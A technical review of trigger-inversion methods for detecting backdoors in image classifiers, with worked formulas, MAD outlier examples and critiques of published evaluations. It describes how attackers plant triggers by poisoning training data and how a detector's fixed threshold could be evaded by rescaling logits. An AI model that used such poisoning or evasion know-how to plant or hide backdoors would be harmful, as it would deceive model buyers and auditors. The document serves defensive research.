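# Black-box and data-free trigger inversion for backdoor detection

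## Trigger inversion and the access it assumes

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker planted, usually during training. The model labels ordinary images correctly, but it assigns images that carry a particular pattern, the trigger, to a target class chosen by the attacker. Trigger inversion checks a finished model for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model, because the inspector does not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. For each class, a program searches for the smallest change that sends all images to that class. If one class needs far less change than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

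Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, requires the inspector to have the model's weights, which let the program compute gradients, and a set of clean images (correctly labelled images without a trigger). Many people with good reason to inspect a model lack one or both, and six later methods try to work without them.

### A white square on a traffic sign

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They stamp the trigger on some of the training images and change those images' labels to the target class. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the resulting training loss as two sums, one over the benign images with their true labels and one over the poisoned images with the attacker's labels. The training algorithm does not have to change, because the network learns to fit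 both sets.

Wang, Yao and colleagues built a typical case in *Neural Cleanse*. They used GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs with 43 classes and colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. They put the square on about a tenth of the training images and relabelled those images as one randomly chosen sign. The trained model classified 97.4% of stamped test images as that sign, a share called the attack success rate (ASR). On unstamped images its accuracy was 96.51%, against 96.83% for the same network trained without the poison, a gap too small to notice when testing the model on ordinary photographs.

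A backdoor trigger works on almost any image, but only in the model that learned it. In contrast, the better-known adversarial example is a small change tuned to fool a model on one particular image. It requires no tampering with the model and generally fails when copied onto another image.

A buyer who outsourced a model's training or downloaded the model might check it for a backdoor, and would have the weights to work with. A customer who pays for API access might also check, but sees only the model's answers to the images they send. In *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) add an outside auditor. They point out that a hospital or a bank may hold the weights but lack the skill to inspect them, and they expect the auditor it hires to work through queries alone, for privacy reasons. That expectation is debatable, since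 an auditor under contract could well receive the weights. The API customer is more clearly limited to queries. None of these inspectors can normally see the poisoned training data, which the vendor keeps.

Trigger inversion is still one of the main tools for detecting backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had teams compete at detecting backdoored models. They name two main strategies, statistical analysis of the weights and trigger inversion, and call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. They also describe it as a technique that uses gradients, so their assessment applies mostly to searches with full access to the model and may not hold for an inspector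 who can only send queries.

### The search for a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two unknowns. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how far the trigger overwrites that pixel. The pattern p holds the colours to write. Stamping a clean image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The white square on the traffic sign is a mask of sixteen ones in a corner, zeros elsewhere, and a white pattern.

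For a candidate class c, the search then looks for the m and p that minimize

(average over clean images of) ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the model's list of class probabilities for the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to class c. The first term is small when the model classifies stamped images as c. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, which measures how much of the image the trigger covers. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues minimize the sum with Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, and adjust λ as they go so that the model classifies more than 99% of the clean images as c once they are stamped. They repeat the search for every class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics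 card. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones plus a random sample cut the total to 1.3 hours.

A planted trigger should give an unusually small mask. If c is the target class in the GTSRB traffic-sign model, the attacker's square, with a mask norm of 16, already flips nearly every image to c, so the smallest mask that does the same can hardly be larger. For any other class, which has no planted trigger, the search has to cover enough of 42 different kinds of sign to make the model classify them all as that class, and that takes many more pixels. The search recovered a mask of norm 14.71 for the target class, in the same corner as the original square.

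The match is not always so close. Wang and colleagues also tested two face-recognition models with a different attack, which designs its trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons inside the network. In one model, the original trigger had a mask norm of 3,481, but the search found a trigger with a mask norm of 311, in another part of the image, that still activated the backdoor. The model had evidently learned to respond to a wider range of patterns than the one the attacker used. A recovered trigger can therefore reveal a backdoor even if it differs from the attacker's trigger.

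### Deciding that a mask is too small

The search returns one mask norm per class, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the inspector needs a rule for deciding whether the smallest norm is abnormal. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

Take a made-up model with ten classes and these mask norms:

8, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 55, 60

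The median is 47. The distances from it, in the same order, are 39, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and their median, the MAD, is 5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD. For the smallest mask, that is 39 / 7.41, or about 5.3. This is above the cutoff of 2, so the test flags the class with norm 8 as the target of a backdoor. The largest mask, at 60, has an index of about 1.8, but the test would not flag it even if the index were higher, because only abnormally small masks count as evidence.

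The test can miss a backdoor if its trigger is large. If the smallest of the ten norms were 33 instead of 8, its index would drop to 1.9 and the test would not flag it. On GTSRB this happened once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, roughly a fifth of the image. The test can also fail when a model has several backdoors. If the five smallest norms in the example were all 8, the median would fall to 28, the scaled MAD would rise to about 30, and the index of the infected classes would be only 0.7. Wang and colleagues saw this on GTSRB when more than 8 of the 43 classes each had their own backdoor. The searches still recovered the right triggers, but the outlier test no longer flagged them.

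Ten classes is also a small sample for a test that assumes a normal distribution. Dong and colleagues found that the MAD rule performed poorly in some such cases and added a second rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. In the example, that threshold is 11.75, so both rules flag the mask of 8.

False alarms are also possible, because a small mask does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 classes that were not targets. Reese and colleagues describe "natural triggers", strong features that can push images from one class to another in a clean model, and report that these caused substantial numbers of false positives in TrojAI.

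### Where the gradients and the clean images come in

In each step of the search, the program stamps a batch of clean images with the current mask m and pattern p, runs them through the model and computes the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each value in m and p moved slightly, and uses Adam to adjust both in the direction that lowers the loss.

The program needs the weights only to work out those changes. Let g be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels of the stamped image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pattern is m · g, and the gradient with respect to the mask is (p − x) · g + λ, where the first term is summed over the colour channels. The inspector already knows m, p, x and λ, so only g is missing. Computing it exactly requires propagating the loss backwards through every layer of the network.

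If the model returns the probability of every class, an inspector without the weights can still compute the loss from a single forward pass, then try many slightly different masks and patterns to see which ones lower it. If the model returns only the winning class, the inspector can no longer compute the loss this way. A change that raises the probability of class c from 2% to 30% looks the same as a change that does nothing, unless it flips the label.

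The search uses clean images as the x in the stamping formula and to check that 99% of them have flipped. Their number and variety matter. With a single image, the search could stop at an adversarial example, a change that fools the model only on that image. Thousands of images from every class rule out such solutions and leave patterns that, like a trigger, work on almost any image. Wang and colleagues used the full training set. When they repeated the experiment with half of the test set, every backdoored model still had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean model stayed below 2. Half of the test set is still thousands of images for most of their datasets, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work for an inspector who has twenty.

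### Two scales of access

Detection methods can be sorted by what the inspector can get from the model and how many clean images the inspector has.

With white-box access, the inspector can read the model's weights and compute gradients. With score access, the inspector can only send images and read the predicted probability of every class, while hard-label access returns only a single class name for each image. Each image sent through the model counts as one query, and queries are the main resource used by an inspector without the weights. The inspector may also have a large set of clean data, a small one, or none, in which case the method is data-free.

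Papers use "black-box" in different senses. DeepInspect, a 2019 method that trains a trigger generator on images reconstructed from the model, is called black-box in its title because it needs no clean images. Dong and colleagues class it as white-box because it needs the model's weights. DF-TND, introduced in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), also needs the weights but no clean images. It starts from random noise and examines how the model's neurons respond. B3D, from Dong and colleagues, has no access to the gradient and estimates it from the model's scores. Their variant B3D-SS does the same using synthetic images. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) uses only predicted labels and 40 clean images per class. DeBackdoor searches a set of trigger templates by simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error, and needs only the model's outputs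 and a small clean set.

| | Large clean set | Small clean set | No clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights and gradients** | Neural Cleanse | | DeepInspect, DF-TND |
| **Score for every class** | B3D | DeBackdoor | B3D-SS |
| **Predicted class only** | | AEVA | |

The division between the first two columns is not sharp. Dong and colleagues gave B3D 1,000 images per class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 50 per class on a ten-class subset of the larger ImageNet, which is close to what AEVA gets. The bottom right corner is empty because none of the six methods works from predicted labels alone with no clean images.

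### What counts as a correct detection

Papers in this field mostly report two figures. Detection accuracy is the share of tested models, clean and backdoored, that the method judges correctly at a fixed cutoff. AUROC, which needs no cutoff, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the five TrojAI image-classification rounds for which Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results, the best entry scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Another team that also used trigger inversion scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds, so results depend a good deal on the implementation.

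AUROC measures only how well a method ranks models, so a method with a near-perfect score can still misclassify many of them if its cutoff is in the wrong place. Detection accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer, and researchers define this differently. Guo and colleagues count a backdoored model as correctly identified only if their method flags the infected class and no other. Dong and colleagues are more lenient, since their totals add up only if a model still counts as correct when the method flags uninfected classes alongside the true target. AUROC is the usual measure for DF-TND and DL-TND, its companion method for small clean sets. For DL-TND, Wang and colleagues report one value for detecting the backdoored model and another for identifying the target class.

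The choice of scoring rule can change a result substantially. Dong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 172 GTSRB models, 43 clean and 129 backdoored, and report 100% accuracy. But in 49 of the backdoored models, it flagged at least one innocent class as well as the right one. The stricter rule counts those 49 as errors, which lowers the accuracy to 72% (123 of 172). Which figure is more useful depends on what the inspector wants to do next. Someone deciding whether to reject a model can tolerate extra flagged classes, but someone who wants to filter out triggered images has to know which trigger is real.

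Differences in the test models matter at least as much. In the DL-TND experiments, Neural Cleanse judged only 54 of 85 clean models and 48 of 85 backdoored ones correctly, about 60% overall. Dong and colleagues got between 95% and 100% with it on their three datasets, but they used different networks and triggers and added their quarter-of-the-median rule. It is therefore best to compare a new method's accuracy with the Neural Cleanse baseline from the same experiment, where there is one.

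## DeepInspect trains a trigger generator on reconstructed images

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tries to find backdoors in trained models without any clean images, because vendors often withhold training data that contains personal information. The inspector reconstructs substitute images from the model, trains a neural network to generate a trigger for any class, and then tests whether one class has an abnormally small trigger.

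Chen and colleagues say the inspector needs to know only the input image size, the number of classes and the confidence scores the model returns for any image. However, the published method also uses gradients.

### Substitute images from the model

Model inversion means reconstructing inputs from a trained model. DeepInspect uses the version from Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), who studied it as a threat to privacy, since an attacker might recover a person's face from a face-recognition model. For a class t, the program looks for an image x that minimizes

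c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

Here f(x; t) is the probability the model assigns to class t, and AuxInfo is an optional penalty for images that break a known constraint. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels until this probability is close to 1. Doing this for every class yields a small labelled dataset. When Chen and colleagues timed the method, they recovered five images per class, or 50 images for a model that classifies the ten handwritten digits and 13,110 for a face-recognition model with 2,622 people.

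The reconstructed images probably look nothing like the training data. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* notes that inversion had worked mostly on simple models, and that an unconstrained gradient search on a deep network easily gets stuck in a local minimum. An, Tao and colleagues (*MIRROR*, 2022) applied a later, more elaborate inversion method to face-recognition models and got images that resembled random noise until they tuned the method's parameters.

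Reconstructed images that look like noise may be good enough for trigger inversion, even though they are useless for stealing a face. The search only needs images that the model assigns to classes other than the target, so that a candidate trigger can change their labels. But a change that flips the labels of fifty reconstructed digits might flip few real ones, in which case we can learn little about the backdoor from its size.

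### One generator for all classes

DeepInspect trains one network for all classes, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. The network, G(z, t), takes random noise z and a class t and outputs a candidate trigger for that class. DeepInspect picks t at random during training, so the same weights learn to produce triggers for every class. Different values of z can give different triggers for the same class. If the attacker's trigger is a fixed white square, every z should give the same output.

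The design comes from conditional generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images of a requested class while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In DeepInspect the inspected model serves as the discriminator. Its weights stay fixed, and only G learns. The loss for G has three parts, each averaged over the reconstructed images x:

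L_trigger = −log D_t(x + G(z, t))

L_GAN = (D_prob(x + G(z, t)) − 1)²

L_pert = max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − threshold)

D_t is the probability that the inspected model gives to class t, so the trigger loss is small when the trigger works. Chen and colleagues include the adversarial loss, L_GAN, to keep triggered images indistinguishable from the originals. The size loss, L_pert, is a soft hinge: it is zero as long as the L1 norm of the trigger stays below a threshold that the inspector sets, and it grows steadily above that. The generator minimizes the weighted sum

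L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert

with γ₁ and γ₂ chosen so that the triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%. Neural Cleanse requires 99%.

The adversarial loss's contribution is unclear. A normal discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real, but an image classifier has no such output, and Chen and colleagues do not define D_prob further. If D_prob is the probability of class t, the adversarial loss pushes the generator in the same direction as the trigger loss and does not make the images more realistic. The re-implementation documented in *model_inspection*, part of the trojanvision software library for backdoor research, omits this loss by default, with γ₁ set to zero.

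Neural Cleanse represents a trigger as a mask and a pattern that overwrite pixels, whereas DeepInspect represents it as the same values added to every image. For a white square the two are nearly equivalent, because adding the maximum value to a pixel and clipping the result always gives white. A grey sticker is harder for DeepInspect to represent, because adding the same value to dark and bright pixels does not make them the same grey. Trigger sizes from the two methods are not comparable, because the L1 norm of G(z, t) measures the total change in pixel values, not the area covered. A faint patch therefore counts for less than a bright patch of the same area.

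### A test that ignores large triggers

Once G is trained, the inspector generates triggers for every class and compares their sizes using a one-sided version of the MAD test in Neural Cleanse. This version computes the MAD only from classes whose trigger sizes fall below the overall median, and keeps the same scaling and cutoff of 2. Chen and colleagues call the resulting index the deviation factor.

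Leaving out the upper half helps when some classes need very large triggers. Suppose that ten classes have these sizes:

8, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 70, 90, 120, 200

The median is 47. The ordinary MAD is 15 because the four largest triggers inflate the spread. The smallest trigger gets an anomaly index of 39 / 22.2, or 1.8, so the ordinary test misses the backdoor. The five classes below the median are at distances of 39, 7, 5, 3 and 1 from it, and the median of these distances is 5. This gives a deviation factor of 39 / 7.41, or 5.3, so the one-sided test detects the backdoor.

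### Five backdoored models

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They backdoored the MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs) models by training them on data in which about 10% of the images had a 4 × 4 pixel white square. They backdoored a standard image network with 1,000 classes (ResNet-18) and two face-recognition models (VGGFace) using the attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons, with triggers that covered 3% to 7% of the image.

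| Backdoored model | Classes | Deviation factor | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3.59 | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 3.15 | 98.9% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 3.82 | 98.3% | 9.4% |
| VGGFace, square trigger | 2,622 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 9.7% |
| VGGFace, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 6.68 | 97.4% | 8.9% |

Every backdoored model had a deviation factor above 2 and every clean model had one below 2, so there were no false positives or false negatives. But the test included only five backdoored models, and a method that misses a third of all backdoors would still catch all five about 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues averaged ten runs of each detection experiment, which reduces the effect of randomness in training the generator but doesn't increase the number of models tested.

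The clean results also contradict the paper's explanation of the cutoff. Chen and colleagues assume that trigger sizes are normally distributed and give a significance level of 5% for a cutoff of 2. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the centre, causing about 60 false alarms in a clean model with 2,622 classes, but they saw none. The sizes must have had a much shorter lower tail than a normal distribution, so the cutoff of 2 is a rule of thumb that happened to separate these models.

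DeepInspect did much worse in an independent test. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-implemented a range of backdoor attacks and defences on one platform and ran them on CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks. DeepInspect's average anomaly index for the true target class ranged from 0.01 to 0.76 across the eight attacks, far below the cutoff of 2. Neural Cleanse exceeded the cutoff for six of them.

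Pang and colleagues also measured how much the recovered triggers overlapped the real ones, dividing the number of pixels that both triggers use by the number that either uses. For the simplest attack, which stamps a fixed patch on the training images, the overlap was 0.25 for DeepInspect and 0.55 for Neural Cleanse. For the attack that targets chosen neurons, it was 0.17 for DeepInspect and 0.70 for Neural Cleanse. DeepInspect did better on only two of the seven attacks for which this measure is defined, and on one of those both methods were close to zero.

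This test used a modified version of the published method. Besides dropping the adversarial loss, the trojanvision version by default replaces the reconstructed images with a tenth of a real dataset. The anomaly index was also the ordinary two-sided one. Still, real images should have made the task easier, and Chen and colleagues say that DeepInspect performs about as well as Neural Cleanse when clean data is available. The TrojanZoo results contradict that. At the least, the method seems to depend heavily on implementation details, and its perfect record on five models is weak evidence of how it would do on other models.

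### Neural Cleanse on reconstructed images

Neural Cleanse can also run without clean data if the inspector gives it reconstructed images, and Chen and colleagues compared it with DeepInspect in this setting. On GTSRB models with square triggers of different sizes, DeepInspect detected the backdoor at every size, while Neural Cleanse missed it when the square measured 2 × 2, 12 × 12 or 16 × 16 pixels.

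The miss at 16 × 16 is expected, because Neural Cleanse fails on GTSRB squares larger than 14 × 14 even with real images. The misses at 12 × 12 and 2 × 2 are probably due to the reconstructed images, especially as the 2 × 2 trigger is the smallest and should stand out most. Since the two methods reportedly do equally well on clean data, these misses suggest that DeepInspect's advantage is that it works better with poor images. One reason may be that a network shared by all classes is less affected by the quirks of a few images in any one class. Chen and colleagues did find that the trigger sizes of uninfected classes varied less with DeepInspect than with Neural Cleanse.

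They also tried an attack with several target classes on MNIST. The attacker uses a single trigger but gives each triggered training image a label drawn at random from a set of targets. The attack succeeds if the model predicts any class in the set. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five targets but not with seven, while Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases.

An outlier test should fail with seven targets out of ten classes, because the median class is then itself a target. DeepInspect's success with five targets is harder to explain. In the one-sided test, even three equally small triggers would mask one another, because they would make up most of the lower half. DeepInspect could have passed only if at least one target's trigger was far smaller than the other targets' triggers.

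That could well happen with this attack. A model trained on random labels should spread its probability over all the targets when the trigger is present, so the generator has to add something extra to make one class the most probable. This may be much easier for some classes than for others. If so, the result depends on chance differences between the classes. Chen and colleagues suggest changing the trigger loss to accept several target classes at once, which would address the problem more directly.

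### Large images and many classes

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the input size for ResNet-18 and VGGFace, has 150,528 values. A generator with that many outputs needs more layers, and Chen and colleagues found that training one took too much computation and was unstable. They instead train an autoencoder on the reconstructed images. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. They then place the decoder between G and the inspected model, so G only has to produce a short code, which the decoder expands into a full-size trigger. According to Chen and colleagues, Neural Cleanse cannot use this method because it searches for a mask and a pattern separately.

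The decoder limits which triggers the generator can find. It has learned to produce only images that resemble the reconstructed ones, so it may blur a square with sharp edges. Chen and colleagues report the sizes of the recovered triggers for these models but not how closely they match the attacker's. But a narrower search can also rule out bad solutions. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) object in *DISTIL* that a search over all possible pixel values may find nothing more than an adversarial perturbation. Their data-free method restricts the search with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

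Using one generator saves time only when there are many classes. On the same graphics card, Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on MNIST and 1.2 times faster on GTSRB. DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on the 1,000-class ResNet-18 and 9.7 times faster on the VGGFace models. These times include reconstructing the images for both methods and training the autoencoder for DeepInspect.

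DeepInspect's 5.3-fold speed advantage on large models may be smaller in practice. Neural Cleanse can run about four times faster if it stops most of its searches early, and Chen and colleagues do not mention using this option. If they did not use it, most of the advantage could disappear. The result for small models is not settled either. Pang and colleagues measured about 410 seconds for DeepInspect and 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, but their version of DeepInspect did not have to reconstruct any images.

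### Repairing a model without clean data

An inspector who has found a backdoor can use the generator to weaken it. Chen and colleagues added generated triggers for the flagged class to 15% of the reconstructed images, kept the original labels, and trained the model on the full set for ten more epochs. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 97–100% to 7.4–9.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most one percentage point. When they used clean images instead of reconstructed ones, the success rate fell to about 3%.

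A success rate near 10% is still a problem in a face-recognition system with 2,622 people, because an attacker who can try repeatedly with different photographs would expect to succeed after about ten attempts. All five repaired models pass DeepInspect's test, with deviation factors between 1.42 and 1.82, so a low deviation factor after repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

Repair also requires the model file because it changes the weights, so Dong and colleagues rule out retraining in their own black-box setting.

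### Whether DeepInspect is black-box

Both of DeepInspect's optimizations, as published, pass gradients through the inspected model, although Chen and colleagues argue that the method works in a black-box setting. They reason that recovering a trigger "does not need any information about model internals", and they propose offering the method as a third-party service that needs only API access. They are right that the inspector doesn't have to examine neurons or know how the layers are arranged.

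Model inversion uses gradient descent on 1 − f(x; t), which requires the derivative of the model's output with respect to every pixel of x. Training the generator G requires the same kind of derivative. The inspector built G and can compute how G's output depends on G's weights, but also has to know how the loss depends on the pixels of x + G(z, t). As in Neural Cleanse, computing that exactly requires the inspected model's weights.

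Dong and colleagues made this objection in 2021, writing that DeepInspect's setting "still requires the white-box access to the model gradients". Guo and colleagues agree that the method is not strictly black-box, because training the generator requires the model's parameters. Similarly, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *model inversion* page, an open-source version of the 2015 inversion algorithm applies to classifiers "which expose class gradients".

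The objection is correct. A hospital that has the weights but no images could use DeepInspect, but a customer with access only to an ordinary prediction API could not, unless the provider also returned gradients with respect to the input.

To run DeepInspect using only scores, the inspector would have to estimate those gradients by randomly changing the pixels many times and recording how the scores change. If each gradient estimate took 50 queries, as in B3D, and each image took 1,000 steps of gradient descent, a number chosen only for illustration, reconstructing one image would take 50,000 queries. Five images for each of the 43 GTSRB classes would take about 11 million queries, and the 13,110 faces for a VGGFace model would take about 656 million, all before the generator starts training. Each training step would then need another 50 queries for every image in the batch.

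Larger images also make the estimates worse. An estimate from 50 random directions in a space of d dimensions has a cosine similarity to the true gradient of roughly √(50/d), where 1 is perfect agreement. The similarity is about 0.13 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and 0.02 for one of 224 × 224, so the inspector would need more queries per step or many more steps for the larger image. Searching over the autoencoder's short codes would reduce d when training the generator. It would not help with reconstructing the images, because the autoencoder learns from those images.

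Researchers studying privacy attacks have found better ways to invert a model through queries. *MIRROR* replaces gradients with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates. When An and colleagues tried it on two commercial face-recognition services, the services classified every reconstructed image as the intended person. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that uses only confidence scores and outperformed a leading gradient-based method on two face-recognition networks. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the number of queries that existing black-box attacks need "impractical" and report better results with about 5% as many.

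At least in *MIRROR*, however, success depends on an image generator already trained on public pictures of the same kind, such as other people's faces. An inspector who could get such pictures would hardly need model inversion, because they could test candidate triggers on the pictures directly.

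## DF-TND starts from random noise and reads the model's neurons

DeepInspect replaces missing clean images with ones reconstructed from the model. DF-TND (data-free TrojanNet detector) needs the model's weights but no images that resemble the training data. It starts from random noise and searches for a small change that activates the neurons near the end of the network as strongly as possible. It then checks whether this change also pushes one class's score far ahead of the others.

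Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that published Neural Cleanse, published DF-TND together with DL-TND, a detector that needs a few clean images. Both methods assume that a backdoor acts as a shortcut through the network, so the trigger produces much the same internal state whatever the image shows. DL-TND tests for this shortcut more directly than DF-TND does.

### DL-TND compares two ways of changing a label

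For each class k, DL-TND computes two kinds of perturbation, each made of a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse. The first is a universal perturbation, a single mask and pattern that has to change the predicted class of every image outside k without changing the predictions for images in k. The second is computed separately for each image outside k and only has to make the model classify that image as k.

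If k is the target of a backdoor, both searches should find something like the trigger. It is the smallest universal perturbation because it moves all other images to k and does not affect images already there. It is probably also the smallest change that moves a single image to k. An uninfected class has no trigger, so the change found for one image is an ordinary adversarial example, and the universal perturbation may send the same image to a different class.

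DL-TND compares the two perturbations by their effect on r(x), the activations (neuron outputs) of the penultimate layer, from which the model computes its class scores. For each image, it computes the cosine similarity between r under the universal perturbation and r under the image's own perturbation. It flags class k if the median similarity across images exceeds a threshold. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not use the size of the trigger to decide.

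Wang and colleagues tested DL-TND on 85 clean and 85 backdoored models with ResNet-50, VGG16 and AlexNet architectures. They gave it five images per class for CIFAR-10 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet, and two per class for GTSRB. The AUROC was 1 for detecting backdoored models and 0.99 for identifying the target class. Even one image per class gave an AUROC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

With a similarity threshold of 0.7, DL-TND judged 166 of the 170 models correctly, while Neural Cleanse judged 102 correctly. With the MAD rule, which Neural Cleanse also uses, DL-TND judged 141 correctly. The second comparison is fairer because Wang and colleagues do not describe choosing the 0.7 threshold on a separate set of models.

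### The DF-TND search

DF-TND begins with a seed image x, which can be random noise or any picture. It stamps the seed with a mask m and a pattern δ, using the same formula as Neural Cleanse, to get x̂(m, δ). It then solves

maximize over m, δ and w: Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x̂(m, δ)) − λ · ‖m‖₁

subject to 0 ≤ δ ≤ 255, m ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ, 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here rᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the penultimate layer and wᵢ is its importance. The second term keeps the mask small. The objective does not include a class, so DF-TND runs one search per seed image rather than one per class.

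With the importance weights, the inspector doesn't have to guess which neurons respond to the trigger. The weights add up to 1, so the best choice for any image is to put all the weight on the most active neuron. The search therefore tries to activate a single neuron as much as possible while changing few pixels.

DF-TND solves this with a proximal gradient method, which takes a gradient step and then applies an exact correction for the penalty and the constraints. It updates the three unknowns in turn, for 5,000 rounds:

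- For the mask, it allows values between 0 and 1. After the gradient step, it moves every value towards zero by λ times the step size and clips the result to that range. If this amount is 0.02, a mask value of 0.50 becomes 0.48 and a value of 0.015 becomes exactly 0, so pixels that contribute little drop out.
- For the pattern, it clips each value to the range from 0 to 255.
- For the importance weights, it subtracts the same constant from all of them and sets negative values to zero, choosing the constant so that the weights again add up to 1.

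The published update for w, read literally, has the wrong sign and would shift importance to the least active neurons. This is probably a misprint, because Wang and colleagues also suggest finding the trigger's neuron by its large weight. They then maximize that neuron's activation alone to sharpen the result.

The detection score uses the logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. For N seed images, the score of class k is the average rise in its logit f_k:

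L_k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [f_k(x̂ᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ)]

DF-TND flags the model as backdoored, with target class k, if L_k ≥ T₂. In one backdoored model, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 for each of ten seeds, while in a clean model no logit rose by more than 10. Wang and colleagues report that any T₂ between 55 and 400 detects more than 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags fewer than 10% of clean ones.

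Whether a fixed threshold works depends on the scale of the logits, even though that range looks wide. An attacker could divide the final layer's weights and biases by 20. The model would still predict the same class for every image, but a rise of 600 would shrink to 30, below the threshold. Comparing L_k across the classes of one model, as the MAD rule does with mask sizes, would avoid this problem.

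### Why strong activation can replace clean images

When Neural Cleanse stamps a candidate trigger on a photograph of a dog, the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for "dog". DF-TND assumes that a trigger strong enough to do this will also stand out in an image without a dog.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) supports this assumption with a simple linear model, in which the effects of the image and the trigger add up. Suppose the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ, meaning that the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least τ. For a clean photograph of a dog, the "dog" logit is then at least τ above the target class's logit. When the trigger is added to the same photograph, the target's logit must be at least τ above the "dog" logit, so the trigger alone must shift the difference between the two by at least 2τ.

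They also point out that the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while the real features of a class vary. Images of birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. The model therefore tends to overfit to the trigger during training, which produces unusually large activations.

A deep network is not linear, so the 2τ bound doesn't carry over exactly. The link between the target's logit and any single neuron is weaker still. Suppose a trigger raises 100 neurons by 5 each, and each has a final-layer weight of 1 for the target class. The target's logit rises by 500, just as it would if one such neuron rose by 500. But DF-TND's objective, with all its weight on one neuron, would be 5 in the first case and 500 in the second. The search could therefore miss a backdoor spread over many neurons.

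This may happen with blended triggers, which lay a faint pattern over the whole image. In *FreeEagle*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest that these triggers affect more neurons than a small patch does. On two of their four datasets, DF-TND detected far fewer of them.

False alarms are likely when a clean class is easy to activate. A stop sign looks much the same in every photograph, so its features repeat across the training data almost like a trigger. The MM-BD paper notes that very uniform classes can create an "intrinsic" backdoor that is hard to tell from a planted one, and that severely imbalanced training data may have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tested DL-TND on traffic signs but not DF-TND, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

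### How well DF-TND did in its own tests

The main test used CIFAR-10 and the nine-class ImageNet subset, with 10 backdoored models, 10 clean ones and 1,000 seed images. The triggers were small shapes on CIFAR-10 and watermarks on ImageNet. The AUROC was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on ImageNet with clean photographs as seeds, and 0.99 on both with random noise. Real images made almost no difference, as expected if the trigger dominates the rest of the picture. But ten models of each kind give only 100 pairs to rank, so an AUROC of 0.99 means that about one pair was in the wrong order.

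Both detectors did worse on weaker backdoors, which Wang and colleagues created by poisoning less of the training data:

| Share of training data poisoned | Average ASR | AUROC, DL-TND | AUROC, DF-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

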